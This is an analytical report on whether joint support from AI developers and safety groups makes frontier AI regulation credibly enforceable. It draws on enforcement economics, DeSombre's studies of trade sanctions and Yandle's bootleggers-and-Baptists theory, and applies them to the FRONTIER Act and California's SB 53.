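# Alliances between AI developers and safety groups, and whether they make regulation enforceable

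## What makes enforcement credible and who the parties are in AI

Companies that build advanced AI systems and non-profit groups that campaign for limits on them sometimes support the same regulation. Some scholars think a law both sides support is more likely to work, since the firms with the most money to fight it have already accepted it. Others think the largest firms support only rules that suit them, and that public-interest groups make those rules look respectable. Whichever view is right, a law can pass and still deter nobody if firms expect that no one will check on them, or that the agency will lose its budget after the next election.

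Credible enforcement, then, means enforcement that regulated firms expect to happen, so that they comply before anyone punishes them.

### The compliance condition

Economists usually start from a comparison that goes back to Jeremy Bentham and that Gary Becker put into modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Complying with a rule costs a firm some amount C: testing, staff, delayed product launches. Violating it costs nothing unless someone finds the violation and punishes it, which happens with probability p and brings a penalty F. A firm that cares only about money complies when

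pF ≥ C

The left-hand side is the expected punishment. In the simplest case, from Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requires an AI developer to commission outside safety tests costing $20 million a year and sets a $50 million fine for skipping them. For the firm to pay that fine, someone has to notice the violation (say a 50% chance), the agency has to decide to bring a case (50%), and it has to win (80%). Multiplying these gives a probability of punishment of p = 0.2, so the expected punishment is $10 million and the firm skips the tests. Legislators could double the fine, which raises the expected punishment to $20 million, just enough to match the cost of the tests. Or they could keep the fine and give the agency enough lawyers to bring a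 case every time it notices a violation. Then p rises to 0.4 and the expected punishment is again $20 million.

Now suppose the firm sees even odds that the next government will drop such cases before they reach court. Its estimate of p falls back to 0.2, and it stops testing. This can happen without any change to the statute, and before the next government takes office, because the firm's decision depends on its own estimate of p.

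Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, lists four assumptions behind the condition: firms are fully informed and maximise their gains, the law defines a violation clearly, punishment is the main reason to comply, and the agency makes the best use of its resources. Two decades of empirical work had given him reasons to doubt all four. For example, workplaces became safer after inspectors from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, imposed penalties, but the size of the penalty made little difference. He attributes this to inspections drawing managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked and would have wanted to fix anyway.

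Fines may still matter. The OSHA fines were tiny, and Scholz himself argues that the largest penalty an agency can credibly threaten determines its bargaining power over every firm it deals with. The $50 million fine in the example above might also be tiny for a developer with several billion dollars of revenue.

C, the cost of compliance, also depends on what rivals do. A developer that delays a launch for testing loses more business if its rivals skip the tests. Scholz cites wartime price controls in the United States, which most companies followed as long as the agency made a credible effort to catch the few determined cheats. So strict enforcement against one firm can lower the cost of compliance for the others.

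### Why the chance of punishment depends on politics

For AI, the assumption about agencies is probably the weakest of the four. Scholz illustrates the problem with speeding. Higher fines should reduce speeding, but police who would rather do less work can respond by patrolling less. In that model, drivers speed as much as before and the police write fewer tickets. A legislature that raises F but neglects p may therefore not reduce violations at all.

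To keep p high, an agency needs money, expertise, legal powers and defenders, and politicians can take away each of these.

Funding is the easiest part of enforcement to remove. Stigler pointed out that a legislature can adjust a policy far more easily through the budget than by amending the statute, and that regulated businesses may lobby to limit the budget or load the agency with costly tasks that crowd out its other work. He saw some good in this, because cutting the enforcement budget is a flexible way to respond if the public decides that an offence isn't serious. But that flexibility is a problem for anyone who wants firms to make expensive safety investments now to avoid penalties several years away.

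Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that even with unlimited money, the US government would for some time have too few technically competent people to oversee the leading AI companies. They also note that the public currently relies on those companies for much of what it knows about the risks of their systems. An agency that lacks experts and relies on the companies for information will struggle to notice violations.

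One level of government can challenge another's legal powers. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that assigned a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order also cut off some federal broadband money for any state whose AI laws counted as "onerous". Even when a state has an AI law and an attorney general willing to use it, firms may doubt that the law will survive.

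Defenders are the people who protest when any of this happens. Without them, a government can deprive an agency of resources with little political backlash. Agencies seem to respond to their political surroundings. Scholz reports that OSHA, a federal agency with one national mandate, enforced its rules more actively in Democratic counties than in Republican ones.

### Passing a law, writing its rules, enforcing it

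People arguing about industry support often treat these three stages as one. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, illustrates how much happens after the first. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Congress has not passed it, and Trahan has since been rewriting it.

If the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had passed as introduced, outside evaluators would judge whether the biggest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It's hard to imagine an agency proving in court that a firm fell short based on that definition alone, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the detailed rules.

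Those would come from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks (their documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks), write licensing rules for the evaluators, and decide which changes to a model require a fresh assessment. Congress would have even less control over some of the detail, because each evaluator would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. And since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, a new administration could put someone with different views in charge of updating the rules.

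According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), enforcement falls to the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

A company can sincerely support a bill like this and then spend the 180 days arguing for weak requirements, or accept the requirements and contest the first fine. Safety groups may likewise put great effort into getting a bill passed and have few staff left to follow a technical rulemaking. Enforcement is another source of friction. Scholz found that groups who benefit from a regulation tend to distrust agency discretion and want inspectors to cite every violation, even where a more cooperative approach would reduce harm further. Developers presumably prefer the discretion. Support for a bill is therefore fairly weak evidence of how either side will behave once it becomes law.

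### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the United States had five to ten of them in mid-2025.

Safety groups, such as Encode AI, Secure AI Now and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), are non-profit organisations that campaign for rules against severe harm from AI. Other public-interest groups have wider or different aims. The watchdog Tech Oversight Project, for example, wants Congress to hold hearings with technology executives and to legislate on social media and data centres as well as AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Groups like this may support an AI safety bill without making it their top priority, which matters when legislators trade one bill against another.

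Smaller AI firms and their investors mostly fall outside the rules for now, but they have reasons to care about them. The firms may grow enough to meet the thresholds, and they also buy from firms that the rules already cover. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), advises companies that depend on advanced AI to expect safety testing and incident reporting to shape their future contracts. Trade associations also speak for technology companies, and they can be more hostile to regulation than some developers are. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

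Independent evaluators, who test models or audit safety practices, are a separate party because laws of this kind would create much of the demand for their work.

Legislators and agencies are also parties, and both change with elections. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress while a Republican president remained in office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says this leaves the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. Lau and colleagues also report that Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If Congress lets state attorneys general opt in to enforcement, results like these will directly affect a developer's estimate of p.

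### How few firms the rules cover

Most current laws and bills use two tests. The first is whether the developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses this figure, according to the statutory text on CounselStack, and so does a bill text from the New York State Senate. The second test is the company's size. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as "large" and takes on extra duties, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

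| Law or proposal | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | "Large": revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, "large" developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, "very large" developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
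| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Very large models | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |

A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little would fall outside California's "large" category but within the lower tier of the FRONTIER Act. That tier starts at average spending of about $330 million a year, a third of the figure in Anthropic's framework. The upper tier starts at about $3.3 billion a year, and only developers in that tier would have to retain a licensed evaluator for ongoing assessment. Other "large" developers would face a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

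Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, described its targets as a "handful of companies". That description fits the bill's thresholds for now, though sponsors have an interest in making a bill sound narrow. It's less clear how long this will last. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of companies should grow more slowly, since one company can train many models. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them.

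Thresholds affect p as well as coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that firms may keep models just under a computing threshold, and that regulators would then have to investigate training practices simply to find out whether the law applies. They prefer a threshold based on company spending, with $1 billion a year as an illustration, partly because legislators and regulators without technical training can track it more easily.

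### Alliances, parallel support and voluntary promises

A mixed coalition exists when companies and public-interest groups support the same rule, whether or not they coordinate. It is an open alliance if they coordinate in public, with a joint statement or negotiated text, and parallel support if each side backs the rule for its own reasons and has promised the other nothing. People use the word "coalition" for both, and sometimes for groups that fit neither definition. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, a "broad coalition" praises the FRONTIER Act. The coalition's nine organisations include safety groups, think tanks and evaluation specialists, but no developer. Several of the nine want changes. ARI, which is not among the nine, also calls for changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

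Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, the draft would require regular reviews by outside evaluators and reports of major incidents to the Department of Commerce, and the FRONTIER Act contains versions of both. If Anthropic and a safety group each push for such a requirement without an agreement between them, they are giving it parallel support, and either can withdraw without breaking a promise. An open alliance makes withdrawing more awkward, but it also ties a public-interest group's reputation to a company it may later need to criticise.

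At the federal level, the Trump administration has largely favoured voluntary commitments by companies alone, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *United States*, an overview of frontier AI rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. He contrasts these with binding state laws. California's has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In the compliance condition, a purely voluntary promise has a legal F of zero. A company might keep it anyway, out of conviction or fear of bad publicity, but raising p cannot lead to a fine.

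A law can turn a promise of this kind into a duty. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that broke its own commitments would be breaking the law. But the company would still write the framework, and unless the Under Secretary set demanding minimum requirements, it could avoid trouble from F by promising very little.

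## The view that joint support makes enforcement credible

If firms comply because they expect punishment, it matters who will press the government to punish them. Some scholars think threats of enforcement are more believable when companies and public-interest groups both want the government to act. Elizabeth DeSombre, a scholar of environmental politics, gives the most detailed version of this argument. She studied why the United States threatens other countries with import restrictions over conservation, and when those threats work.

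### From a domestic rule to a threat abroad

In *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (1995), DeSombre examined the 13 US laws then in force that used import restrictions to push other countries to adopt conservation measures. The title comes from Bruce Yandle's name for a coalition in which one side wants a rule for profit and the other wants it on moral grounds. DeSombre concluded that the laws weren't simply attempts by industry to escape foreign competition.

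Her argument starts with a conservation rule that costs American firms money. They may have fought environmentalists over it and lost. The rule gives an advantage to foreign competitors who don't have to follow it, so the American firms want the government to apply it to those competitors or keep their goods out. Environmentalists want the same thing, because a rule that covers only American firms protects only some of the animals.

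Shrimp fishing is a good example. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, so the United States requires its own shrimp fishers to fit a trapdoor that lets turtles out. The trapdoor costs money and may also let some shrimp out. From 1991, countries could sell shrimp to the United States only if they showed they were taking specified steps to protect turtles, as DeSombre recounts in *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy*.

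A foreign government then has to decide whether to believe the threat. Governments often have reasons to back down from a trade dispute, such as keeping an ally happy or prices low. But American shrimp fishers gain if the imports stop, and environmentalists will complain if the American government lets the matter drop. With both groups pushing for sanctions, the American government will find it harder to abandon the threat.

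In the terms of the compliance condition, a foreign government gives way when

qM ≥ A

where q is the chance that the United States really closes its market, M is what the country's exporters would lose if it did, and A is the cost of adopting the rule. Suppose (with invented numbers) that exporters would lose $20 million a year and that protecting turtles would cost them $5 million. Their government should give way if it sees at least a one-in-four chance that the United States will act. A country whose exporters would lose only $2 million should keep its old nets even if it's certain of being shut out. Joint support can raise q, but it does nothing for M.

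DeSombre points out that the most successful sanctions never have to be imposed, because the threat alone changes behaviour. This report uses "credible enforcement" in the same sense, except that the target is a firm rather than a country.

### How DeSombre tested the argument

The 13 laws can't settle much by themselves. They all passed, so they don't reveal how often a similar coalition tried and failed.

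DeSombre's later book, *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), has a better design. She examined major US regulations on endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries, and compared those the United States had tried to extend to other countries with those it hadn't. She defined an attempt as legislation in Congress, according to Dimitris Stevis's 2001 review of the book.

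DeSombre found that the United States typically pushed other countries to regulate only when their behaviour damaged the environment and domestic rules put its own firms at a disadvantage. Neither environmentalists nor industry got an attempt under way in any of her cases without engaging the other side's interests.

DeSombre then looked at why the targeted countries gave way, when they did. If they had done so because they thought the rule was legitimate, policies adopted through multilateral channels should have done better, but she found no such relationship. The countries' own environmental interest didn't seem to play a dominant role either, although she acknowledges that her cases were mostly contentious. Countries that saw a benefit in a rule may have adopted it without a fight and so never entered her sample.

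The best predictor was a credible threat combined with market power in the resource at issue. Threats worked best when the United States stood to gain from carrying them out, for instance by shutting a major competitor out of its market. A threat is easy to believe when the person making it would welcome a reason to act on it.

Ozone protection was the most successful case. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, also created its own market pressure by barring members from trading those chemicals with countries that hadn't signed.

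It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the coalition. According to Stevis, DeSombre thinks a strong alliance at the sanctions stage makes a threat more credible because its members push the government to follow through. But if every attempt required both sides to have an interest in it, there are no attempts without a coalition to compare against. The evidence has to come from differences in the strength of the alliances, which are hard to separate from differences in how much money the industry stood to make. Her work therefore gives stronger support to the claim that joint interests lead governments to make threats than to the claim that joint support makes those threats credible.

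Stevis objects instead that the theory treats the government as little more than a recipient of pressure. Officials may not want sanctions to succeed if the sanctions would damage a trading system the government cares about more. He also doubts that lessons from a dominant country apply to weaker ones.

### Where the threats failed

One clear failure was the attempt to persuade other countries to regulate tuna fishing in their exclusive economic zones, the coastal waters where they control fishing.

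A separate tuna dispute concerned dolphins, which drown in tuna nets. The United States refused to import tuna from countries whose fleets killed more than 1.25 times as many dolphins as the American fleet did that year. Foreign crews therefore couldn't know while fishing whether they were within the limit. Panels under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules, twice ruled against the import ban. DeSombre considers the moving limit bad drafting that the law didn't need. The limit also illustrates why raising the chance of punishment does little good if the target can't tell which actions will lead to it.

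Austria tried something similar with tropical timber. It required labels on all tropical wood and raised its tariff on tropical timber products by 70%, intending to spend the money on sustainable forestry. Exporting countries complained and threatened to boycott Austrian companies, and Austria repealed the law. DeSombre criticises the tariff because it applied to all tropical timber, including wood from well-managed forests, so exporters could not avoid it by managing their forests better. Market power probably mattered too, since Austria is a small market and the exporters seem to have had at least as much leverage over Austrian firms as Austria had over the exporters.

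The shrimp law nearly fell short for a different reason. The State Department at first applied it only to the Caribbean and western Atlantic, on the grounds that this was the turtles' migratory range. Environmental organisations led by the Earth Island Institute sued, and in December 1995 a US trade court ruled that the law covered every country that catches shrimp, which brought the number of countries subject to it to 70. This fits Stevis's point about reluctant officials, but it also shows that a public-interest partner can get a law applied more widely by suing. Several Asian countries then took the case to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled against the import ban in 1998.

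Some fishing vessels register under "flags of convenience", meaning the flags of countries that haven't joined the relevant fishing agreements. According to DeSombre's *Fishing under Flags of Convenience* (2005), efforts to persuade those countries to join have had little success. DeSombre looks to market power as an alternative.

### What joint support tells legislators

In all these cases, American firms wanted their government to punish somebody else. A domestic AI law is different because an agency may have to punish the same developers who support the law. Any argument for joint support of a domestic law therefore has to rest on more general mechanisms.

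One argument for this view is that joint support informs legislators who lack the expertise to judge a rule themselves. Developers know what a safety test costs and whether their engineers can carry it out, so their support suggests that a rule is workable. Safety groups care about whether the rule prevents harm, so their support suggests that it's worthwhile.

Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 60% chance of being workable and, independently, a 50% chance of being worthwhile, so a 30% chance of being both. Suppose also that developers support 90% of workable rules and 20% of unworkable ones, while safety groups support 90% of worthwhile rules and 40% of pointless ones. (All of these numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, support from developers raises the chance that the bill is workable to 87%, and support from safety groups raises the chance that it's worthwhile to 69%. If both groups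 support the bill, the chance that it's workable and worthwhile doubles to 60%. If one group supports it and the other's position is unknown, the chance is 42–44%.

The signal is weaker if developers have other reasons to back an unworkable rule. If they support 60% of unworkable rules, perhaps because those rules would hurt smaller competitors more, the final figure drops from 60% to 48%.

In this example, coordination between the two sides makes no difference. An open alliance might even be less informative than parallel support, because the safety group may have endorsed a rule it doesn't think is very good in exchange for a concession elsewhere.

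Political scientists have tested whether policymakers respond to this kind of signal. Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) starts from the idea that a coalition of different interests signals broad support, but that its members may have weaker incentives to contribute. Across 50 policy issues in five European countries, diverse coalitions were more successful than homogeneous ones on highly salient issues and less successful on issues with low salience. Junk's *Signal Rockets in a Crowd* suggests that policymakers need such signals most when they face many lobbying groups at once and want a shortcut for judging what people prefer.

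*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) comes closer to addressing enforcement. Dwidar collected public comments co-signed by several organisations on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of organisationally diverse coalitions, but didn't similarly favour those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

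These results are in some tension. Most agency rulemaking gets little public attention, so on Junk's pattern homogeneous coalitions should do better there. The difference might come from the setting, since Junk studied European policy issues and Dwidar studied American agencies, or from how each defines diversity. It matters for a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which leaves most of its substance to a later rulemaking. If Junk's pattern holds, a joint campaign by developers and safety groups should help most while the bill is in the news, though Dwidar's results suggest it could still help with the detailed rules, provided the developers don't run it.

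In both studies, the groups chose which issues to form coalitions on. They may have picked issues where they expected to win anyway, or ones where they expected a hard fight, and either would distort the comparison. More importantly, both studies measure influence over policy and don't track what happens afterwards to inspections, penalties or the agency's budget. They are decent evidence that policymakers listen to diverse coalitions, but very indirect evidence that regulated firms expect punishment as a result.

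### Who notices violations

Developers and safety groups are also likely to notice different things. A developer hires people who used to work at its rivals, and its engineers can often guess how long a rival's testing should have taken. Safety groups read the published safety frameworks, hear from whistleblowers, and can go to court when an agency reads a law too narrowly, as the turtle campaigners did. Some theories of regulation would formalize this by giving public-interest groups a role alongside the agency and the firm.

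If developers would notice 40% of violations and safety groups 30%, and what one notices is independent of what the other does, then between them they notice

1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58%

In the earlier example, where the agency brought half of its possible cases and won 80% of those, better detection raises the probability of punishment from 16% with developers alone to about 23%. With a $50 million fine, the expected punishment is $11.6 million, well below the $20 million cost of the tests. Better detection helps, but not enough if the agency doesn't pursue half of the violations it hears about. A developer also has no reason to report itself, so it contributes only by watching its rivals.

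Direct evidence for this mechanism is limited. The monitors in Sean Mulholland's chapter "Moralists, Moonshiners, and Monitors" are tyre-pressure sensors, not people checking compliance. Boudreaux and Meiners summarise the chapter's history of these devices in *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020), which includes the chapter. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader pressed for them decades before they became compulsory. Manufacturers were already selling them and stood to sell far more under a mandate. Congress mandated them in the TREAD Act of 2000, which followed tyre failures and rollovers involving Ford Explorers with Firestone tyres, as Mulholland (2025) explains in *Don't TREAD on Anyone?*.

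The story is more useful for assessing other parts of the argument. Boudreaux and Meiners report that the mandate costs billions of dollars a year and may have made driving less safe. They are sceptical of regulation in general, but if they're right about this mandate, support from a safety campaigner and an industry was poor evidence that the rule was worthwhile. The sensor makers stood to gain from a mandate, much as independent evaluators of AI models do now.

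There was some scrutiny after the TREAD Act passed, though it was directed at the agency. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in a court brief that the final tyre rule violated the wording of the Act, and that the agency had tailored the rule to accommodate an ineffective type of sensor. A group that helps pass an AI law can also challenge the agency's rules in court, if it has the lawyers and the legal right to sue.

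### Who defends the agency

An agency that punishes a powerful company creates political opposition, and joint support from developers and safety groups might give it enough backing to survive. DeSombre's coalitions provide this kind of support when they press the government to carry out a threat.

In the simplest model, an agency brings a case only if the political support for doing so exceeds the political damage. Say that punishing a large developer does 5 units of political damage, in arbitrary units. Safety groups and the other developers each offer support worth 6 units to a government that listens to them, but only 1.5 to one that doesn't. One party listens to safety groups and the other to business.

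| Who supports the case | Government that listens to safety groups | Government that listens to business |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups only | 6, so the agency acts | 1.5, so it doesn't |
| Safety groups and other developers | 7.5, so the agency acts | 7.5, so the agency acts |

A developer may think the two possible governments are equally likely. If only safety groups support the law, it then expects the agency to act on half of the violations the agency notices. If developers and safety groups both support the law, it expects the agency to act on all of them. With the detection rate, court record and fine from the earlier example, this raises the expected punishment from $10 million to $20 million, just enough to make the tests worth running.

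In this model, joint support is useful mainly because it helps enforcement survive an election that changes the party in power. Doubling the number of supporters helps less if they all have influence with the same party.

The argument is weak in assuming that the other developers would speak up. They might want the agency to punish a rival that skipped its tests, since that rival gets to market sooner. But they might also worry about being punished next, and so prefer an agency that is reluctant to punish anyone. If they stay silent, the government that listens to business hears only from safety groups and the offender, and the expected punishment falls back to $10 million. This problem hardly arises in DeSombre's cases, because the American shrimp fishers did not risk facing an import ban themselves.

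### Would developers want foreign rivals bound?

DeSombre's cases are environmental, so applying them to AI is an inference. But AI developers do face foreign competition, and some of their leaders are asking for rules with international reach. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Access to frontier models and markets would serve as leverage for compliance.

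Developers' motive to have foreign rivals regulated too, which DeSombre describes, should be stronger when domestic rules are stricter. A developer that only has to publish and follow a safety framework loses little to a foreign rival that doesn't. If it had to delay each launch by several months for outside testing, it would care much more whether its rivals had to do the same.

But stricter rules should also make developers more eager to get rid of the rules at home. DeSombre's coalitions form after industry has lost the argument over domestic rules. American AI developers haven't lost it yet, since Congress hasn't passed a federal law and the state laws may not survive. As long as developers have a realistic chance of weakening the domestic rules, we can't assume they will work to extend them abroad. Altman's proposal is some evidence of interest in international rules, but OpenAI gives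 up very little by making it.

Axios reports that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want outside testing of frontier models and a body that can limit access to dangerous ones. The supporters it quotes or names for Hassabis's plan, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, also come from industry, so this isn't evidence of a coalition between developers and safety groups. Safety groups presumably have their own reasons to want foreign developers bound, since a dangerous model can do harm across borders, but they would have to decide whether this kind of forum is the way to do it.

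### Access to models and access to markets

Altman's two levers would give American developers opposite incentives. Closing the US market to an uncertified foreign developer would send its customers to American companies, so those companies would want the government to follow through. This closely resembles the shrimp ban, and it is the situation in which DeSombre found threats most successful. Withholding American models from an uncertified country would take customers away from American developers, which would give them a reason to lobby for exceptions.

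The US government can apparently restrict access to models when it wants to. According to Axios, it intervened twice in the summer of 2026 over cybersecurity fears, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such restrictions could put real pressure on a country whose businesses depend on American AI. They would put much less pressure on a foreign developer with a capable model of its own, which is the kind it is most important for a safety agreement to cover.

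Whether market access works better depends on M, the amount a foreign developer would lose if it were banned from the American market. A developer that sells mainly outside the United States could ignore the threat of a ban, however united the ban's American supporters were. A ban would also be harder to apply to AI than to shrimp. Companies that buy AI services would probably obey it, but a model that anyone can download doesn't have to pass through a port, where officials could stop it.

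Fisheries offer a possible model for certification. Every two years the United States identifies countries whose vessels reportedly fish illegally, then decides whether to certify those countries. *Unilateral Trade Measures and the Importance of Defining IUU Fishing* describes how a negative decision can close US ports and markets to their vessels and catch. An AI forum could copy this, but to avoid repeating the mistake of the dolphin limit, it would have to let developers find out before a launch what they had to do to be certified.

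The forum would have no power to close anyone's market. Conconi, an economist who has studied international agreements, notes that without a supranational authority, these agreements depend on the parties making credible threats to punish each other. In an example from DeSombre's work, members of the wildlife trade treaty CITES suggested trade sanctions over illegal wildlife trade in China and Taiwan but never required anyone to impose them. The United States then imposed sanctions on Taiwan by itself.

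For AI, this probably means that a US-led forum's decisions would be credible only to the extent that the US government was willing to act on them. It might be quite willing to act against a foreign developer with many American customers, but it's harder to see it shutting OpenAI out of foreign markets because a forum had refused to certify it. Amodei's proposal is more relevant to American developers, since he wants a federal agency that has the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and these reviews could later become a condition of selling in the market. Altman's forum could complement either proposal, but without a domestic regulator, his own company would face little risk of punishment.

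## The view that joint support lets large firms write the rules to suit themselves

DeSombre took the idea of bootleggers and Baptists from Yandle, an economist who drew a gloomier lesson from it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle describes joining a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators economics, but many already knew it. He was more surprised that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

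The name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day.

### What each partner supplies

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argues that a rule needs both moral appeals and campaign contributions to pass. The Baptists supply a public reason for the rule, and the bootleggers supply money, spending part of the profit they expect to make from it. A politician who backs the rule gains support from voters who like to endorse shared values and gets help with the cost of staying in office. Regulators may also be content, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce and leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong.

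The partners care about different parts of the law. Bootleggers want to stop legal shops from selling liquor on Sundays, but they would oppose a ban on drinking it, which Baptists might welcome. So it is hard to predict from a bill's stated aim which partner will be happier with the final text. That is a reason to watch the rulemaking that would follow a bill like the FRONTIER Act.

Yandle also expects the Baptists to monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. Optimists similarly argue that safety groups will notice violations and complain about them. Both think campaigners make enforcement more likely, but Yandle adds that the campaigners may be doing unpaid work for a company that wants its competitors watched.

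### Why such rules last

A rule of this kind results from an expensive political fight, and the winners have reasons to defend it. Anyone who wants to repeal it has to take on both groups at once. Yandle suggests that a reformer should start by cutting paperwork, because that saves firms and agencies money without disturbing the bargain between the rule's supporters.

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with government experience, supports the claim about durability. It finds that these coalitions often resist individual deregulatory measures, even though companies generally say they want less regulation. Its evidence is the author's experience and a review of the first 18 months of the first Trump administration, so it illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

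A law can stay on the books while its enforcement collapses. According to *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), enforcement actions under the US Clean Water Act fell to 27% of their 1977 peak by 1982, then rose after a backlash to 30% above the 1977 level in 1984.

Steady, credible enforcement doesn't make a rule good, and the compliance condition doesn't cover whether compliance benefits anyone. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States celebrated, as did most environmental groups, while miners of cleaner western coal lost much of their advantage.

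Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a required scrubber costs a plant $20 million a year, and that the plant could reach the same level of pollution by spending an extra $5 million a year on cleaner coal. If the fine is $50 million and inspectors catch every violation, the plant installs the scrubber. The rule is perfectly enforced, but the additional $15 million a year does nothing except protect eastern mines.

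Another of Yandle's examples is less damning. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser limited logging on 320,000 acres to comply, but the rules also closed more than five million acres of federal land to logging, which pushed up the price of lumber. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81% from a year earlier. Yandle counts this as a success for the bootleggers, but the restrictions presumably helped the owls too. A company can profit from a rule that achieves its purpose, so the presence of a bootlegger doesn't by itself show that a law is bad.

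The theory has a bigger problem explaining which rules last. Yandle says that once you know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere. If they do, their presence can't explain why some rules survive and others don't. To show that having both helps a rule last, he would need to compare rules that had both kinds of supporter with rules that had only one, and most of his examples had both.

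Yandle does say that a coalition might break up because of new technology, changes in costs, shifts in population, or evidence that a rule harms the people it was supposed to help. He argues, for instance, that microwave and satellite transmission made AT&T's protected telephone business less attractive than the newer markets that regulation kept it out of. AI methods change faster than telephone networks did. A developer that supports a testing requirement in 2026 might want to scrap it by 2029 because the tests no longer suit its models, so these coalitions may be less durable in AI than in liquor.

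### Capture and raising rivals' costs

Yandle presents his theory as a footnote to the work of George Stigler, whose 1971 article on economic regulation is the classic statement of regulatory capture. Capture is the steering of a law or agency towards the interests of the firms it regulates. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" (quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He wanted to predict which of the many interest groups that try to capture regulators would succeed. The usual answer is small, organised groups with a lot at stake. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 and gives four companies $40 million each, customers lose $40 million more than the companies gain, but no single customer loses enough to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile.

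Sam Peltzman, another economist, added that politicians have to balance the demands of several groups, so no group gets everything it wants. Yandle added in turn that a public-interest argument lets politicians give an industry what it wants without appearing to.

An established company may want a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. In the earlier example, outside safety tests cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion, but 20% for one with $100 million, which might leave the market. If several small developers left and the large one picked up $200 million of their business, keeping a fifth of that as profit, it would gain $40 million from a rule that cost it $20 million, even if the tests never found a dangerous model.

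This argument depends heavily on the rule applying to small firms. Exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the threshold California uses for its extra duties, weakens it.

| Annual revenue | Cost of tests as a share of revenue, no exemption | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $550 million | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

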